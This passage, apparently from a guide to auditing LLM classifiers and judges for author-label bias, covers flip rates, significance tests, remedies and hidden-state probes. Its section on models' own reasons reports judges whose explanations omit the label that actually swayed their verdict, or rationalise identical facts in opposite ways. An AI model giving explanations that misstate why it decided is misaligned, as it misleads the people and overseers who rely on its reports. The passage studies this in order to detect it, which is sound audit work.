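where σ is the typical spread of the scores when nothing changes and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 1.28 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 90%. The trial run had a spread of 0.536, and Popov wanted to detect a difference of 0.1 points. That requires about 600 gradings per name, or 150 for each of the four documents. The whole experiment cost about $36, so expense is rarely a good excuse for leaving out the repeats.

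### A worked audit

Suppose a moderation classifier judges 1,000 real posts under label A and again under label B. The verdict differs for 60 posts. The classifier rates 45 of them "hateful" only under label A and the other 15 only under label B. When the auditor resubmits 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs unchanged, 20 verdicts change.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
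| Run-to-run variation | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% |
| Excess over run-to-run variation | 6% − 2% | 4 points |
| Net shift towards "hateful" under label A | (45 − 15) ÷ 1,000 | 3 points |
| McNemar's test | (45 − 15)² ÷ (45 + 15) | 15 |

The excess of 4 points is the best simple estimate of how much the label adds to ordinary noise. Both counts vary by chance, and if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the excess is about 2.3 to 5.7 points. So the label almost certainly has some effect, but the auditor shouldn't report it as exactly 4 points.

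McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 940 pairs that didn't flip and treats the other 60 as coin tosses. If the label had no overall direction, about 30 flips would go each way, with a standard deviation of √60 ÷ 2, or 3.87. The 45 flips towards "hateful" are 15 more than expected, which is 3.87 standard deviations. Squaring that gives a test statistic of 15, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A statistic of 15 or more would occur by chance in only about one in 9,000 audits.

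Run-to-run variation doesn't bias this test, because it should cause about as many flips in one direction as in the other. If it accounts for 20 of the 60 flips, 10 each way, the label accounts for roughly 35 towards "hateful" and 5 away from it.

However, opposite flips cancel in this test, as they do in the net shift. With 30 flips each way, the result would be 0, so the auditor also needs to report the excess.

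Published results often leave out the flip rate, but it can sometimes be estimated from the net shift and the significance test. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Those figures imply that about 350 decisions changed between versions, roughly 220 in favour of the minority-religion applicants and 130 against. That is a flip rate of around 14%, nearly four times the net shift. The model gave only one answer per version, so some of the 350 changes are probably run-to-run variation.

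An auditor who compares many labels will find some "significant" differences by luck. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. The simplest correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each p-value would have to be 0.25% or lower, and the result in the worked audit would easily meet that threshold.

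### When nothing flips

An auditor who finds no flips in 1,000 independent pairs can be 95% confident only that the true flip rate is no higher than about 0.3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%.

If no pair flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, or 0.3% for 1,000 pairs. On a platform that classifies a million posts a day, that rate would mean that 3,000 of them could get a different class under another label. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 pairs without a flip. The limit applies only to texts like those in the sample, so testing 1,000 harmless posts about cooking would reveal very little about how a classifier handles political insults.

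### Direction, group and document

The auditor should report flips in each direction separately, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did by listing how often author details turned an acceptance into a rejection and the reverse. The auditor should also break the results down by kind of text. If 40 of the 45 flips towards "hateful" were in posts about immigration, the 6% average would greatly understate the problem for people who write about immigration and overstate it for everyone else.

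Results for each document matter too, because the same name can raise one text's score and lower another's, as in Popov's experiments. But a flip in a single document is weak evidence when the classifier has given only one answer per label. About a third of the flips in the worked audit are noise, so three flips printed as examples would probably include at least one that the label didn't cause. Running each example ten more times under both labels would show which ones are reliable.

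### What happens after the classifier answers

A flip rate doesn't measure harm, which also depends on which answer was right and what somebody then does with it. Suppose experts read the 60 posts that flipped in the worked audit, without seeing the labels:

| Posts | Experts say harmless | Experts say hateful |
|---|---|---|
| "Hateful" only under label A (45) | 36 | 9 |
| "Hateful" only under label B (15) | 5 | 10 |

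Under label A, the classifier gets 46 of these posts wrong, flagging 36 harmless ones and missing 10 hateful ones. Under label B, it gets 14 wrong, flagging 5 harmless posts and missing 9 hateful ones. It misses nearly the same number of hateful posts under both labels, so almost all the extra errors under label A fall on people who wrote harmless posts.

If the platform deletes flagged posts automatically, those 36 authors lose their posts. If a moderator reviews each flagged post first, the main harm may be 36 short delays, provided the moderator doesn't see the label and react to it as the classifier did. The same flip rate could therefore be tolerable with review but not with automatic deletion. Popov similarly describes whether to tolerate a filename's effect as an economic decision, which requires knowing how much both the people who decide and the people who apply lose from each kind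 of error.

### Why the model's own reasons are poor evidence

Reading a model's explanations for mentions of the author would be much easier. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six LLMs had to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories, and briefly explain each choice. Labels followed the texts, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other, and a second run swapped the labels.

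On average, the explanations mentioned the labels 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories. The averages cover some very different cases:

| Model and task | Labels | Net shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | human or LLM | 45 points | 1.5% |
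| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures they report are differences in how often the model chose the first text. These figures are net shifts, so the flip rates may be higher.

The averages of 10% and 2% make the explanations look worse than they are, because they include cases where the labels didn't affect the choice and there was nothing to mention. In the first row of the table, though, at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 choices must have changed when the dates were swapped, and none of its explanations mentioned a date.

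The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3 mentioned the authors' ethnicity in nearly half its explanations, although swapping it made little overall difference. Gender and ethnicity had small net effects on all six models.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment with two models, found no mentions of the labels in the models' explanations. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, but its explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

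These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt asked for only a brief explanation of why one text was better, which left little room for anything else. Arcuschin and colleagues let their models reason at more length and counted only cases where the decision had changed. The sentence about religion was cited as a reason in 12.4% of the responses. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as decisive when it rejected one version and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other, although the debts were the same. The models did cite many of the other attributes in the study. It is therefore a useful warning when a model cites an author label in its explanation, but the matched pairs are still needed when it doesn't.

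### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label | all flips caused by that label | loses useful context; proxies remain |
| Average over labels | all flips caused by those labels | one run per label; effects common to all labels remain |
| Train on swapped pairs | some flips | needs access to training; can lower accuracy |
| Use fictional names | associations with a known person | the name may still suggest gender or origin |
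| Add a warning to the prompt | unreliable | almost free, but may give false confidence |
| Combine several models | effects that differ between models | more runs; shared effects remain |

Removing the label is the simplest remedy and should be the default when there is no good reason for the label to affect the answer. When there is a good reason, removing the label can reduce accuracy, as in the experiment with parliamentary speeches, where leaving out the parties would lower accuracy on later debates by 12 percentage points. The label also has to be removed from every text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave lower marks to a file with no name than to the same file from "Sergey", so removing the names from only some submissions would put those authors at a disadvantage.

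Averaging over labels means running the classifier on the text once under each label and averaging the probabilities. If a post has a 62% probability of being "hateful" under label A and 44% under label B, its average is 53%, whoever wrote it. The author's true label therefore can't flip the result. This method can suit a classifier that was trained on text with author labels and gives odd results without them. But if attributing a post to anyone makes it score as less hateful, as may happen when it reads as reported speech, the average will be too low for every author.

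Training on swapped pairs means adding copies of the training texts with a different author label but the same class, so that the classifier learns to ignore the author label. The measured results come from a related method in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022), which swapped words inside the texts, such as "she" for "he" or "temple" for "church", and retrained three simple classifiers. It counted a text as flipped if any swapped version got a different class.

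| Texts | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 4.55% | 2.77% | 3.2 points |
| Film reviews | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.7 points |
| Text messages (spam or not) | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.3 points |

Retraining removed between a third and a half of the flips, but in all three cases accuracy fell by more than the flip rate did. Some of that loss may be avoidable. Lohia's word lists pair "god" with "devil" and "help" with "no-help", and each new text kept the original's class even when the swap changed the meaning. Swapping an author label doesn't change the words, so it should reduce accuracy less, except where the label ought to affect the judgment. For example, a classifier trained this way on reclaimed slurs would learn to ignore who is speaking, even though that should affect how the slur is judged.

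Fictional names did better. When Elbouanani and colleagues substituted them for the names of politicians mentioned in news sentences, the answers became more consistent. But women's names still scored 0.03 above the average and men's names 0.01 below it, and the substitution also removes some context.

Warnings have the weakest record. They didn't help with the Austrian manifesto sentences, and the drop in exaggeration that Jeoung and colleagues reported may come from a change in the number of repeats. For Llama 3 8B, their measure of exaggeration rose from 10.84 to 16.89 after the warning. The results varied so much from question to question that the rise could be chance, but they don't show that the warning helped. None of these figures are flip rates, so anyone who adds a warning should run the matched pairs again to see if it worked.

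Popov suggests averaging the marks of several models over several runs. More runs of the same model reduce noise but not the effect of the name. Adding other models can reduce that too, and Popov's published figures are enough to estimate by how much. Here is the difference in marks between documents with an LLM's name and documents with a person's name or none (first row) or a person's name only (second row):

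| Texts | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four human-written documents | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 90 LLM-written texts | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

On the first set, Sonnet's error partly cancelled the errors of the other two models. On the second, all three models marked the LLM names down by nearly the same amount, so averaging them didn't reduce the error. Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, so an auditor can't assume that their errors will cancel.

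### Looking inside the model

An audit of inputs and outputs shows that a label changed a model's judgment, but not what changed inside the model. Xu and colleagues looked for that change in hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of an LLM produces as it processes a text. They recorded the hidden states of three open models while each model scored an answer, first without an irrelevant cue and then with one. The seven kinds of cue included a note on the author's social group and a prefix that credited the answer to GPT-4 or the much weaker GPT-2.

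When a cue changed the score, it also tended to push the hidden state in a particular direction, with a somewhat different direction for each kind of cue. To test whether this direction mattered, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state themselves:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

When α was positive, the model gave an answer without the cue a low score like those the cue had caused. When α was negative, an answer with the cue returned to near its original score. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction had an effect at least ten times smaller. This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that it is the only way a cue affects the score. They also describe the experiment as a test of cause and effect, not a method for removing bias.

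The more practical result is a simple program that uses the hidden states to predict which answers will lose at least one point because of a cue. On three sets of questions it hadn't trained on, it had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that if given one answer that lost at least a point and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time. An LLM that read only the text scored 0.63, and guessing would score 0.5. A more complex program did better on familiar kinds of questions (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

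An alarm that is wrong in 18% of such comparisons can flag cases for review, but it can't show that a score is fair. The 0.82 also seems to cover all seven kinds of cue together, so the alarm's accuracy for author labels alone is unclear. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually provide for models like GPT and Claude. For an explicit author label, running the text again without the label is simpler and measures the effect directly. The alarm would be more useful for cues that nobody can cleanly remove, such as an author's tone.

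### What an audit report should contain

- The model's exact version, its settings, the full prompt and the dates of the runs.
- Every route by which an author label can reach the model, and how the auditor checked each one.
- Which labels may affect the class and why, as written down before the runs.
- Where the texts came from, how many were close calls and how the auditor weighted them.
- Results for the blind condition, the neutral attribution, each label and the exact repeats.
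- The number of flips in each direction, the flip rate, the excess over run-to-run variation and the net shift, with margins of error and the number of comparisons.
- Results by group and by document, including those where nothing changed.
- Which answers were right, and what happens to an author after each class.
- The same measurements, plus accuracy, after any remedy.
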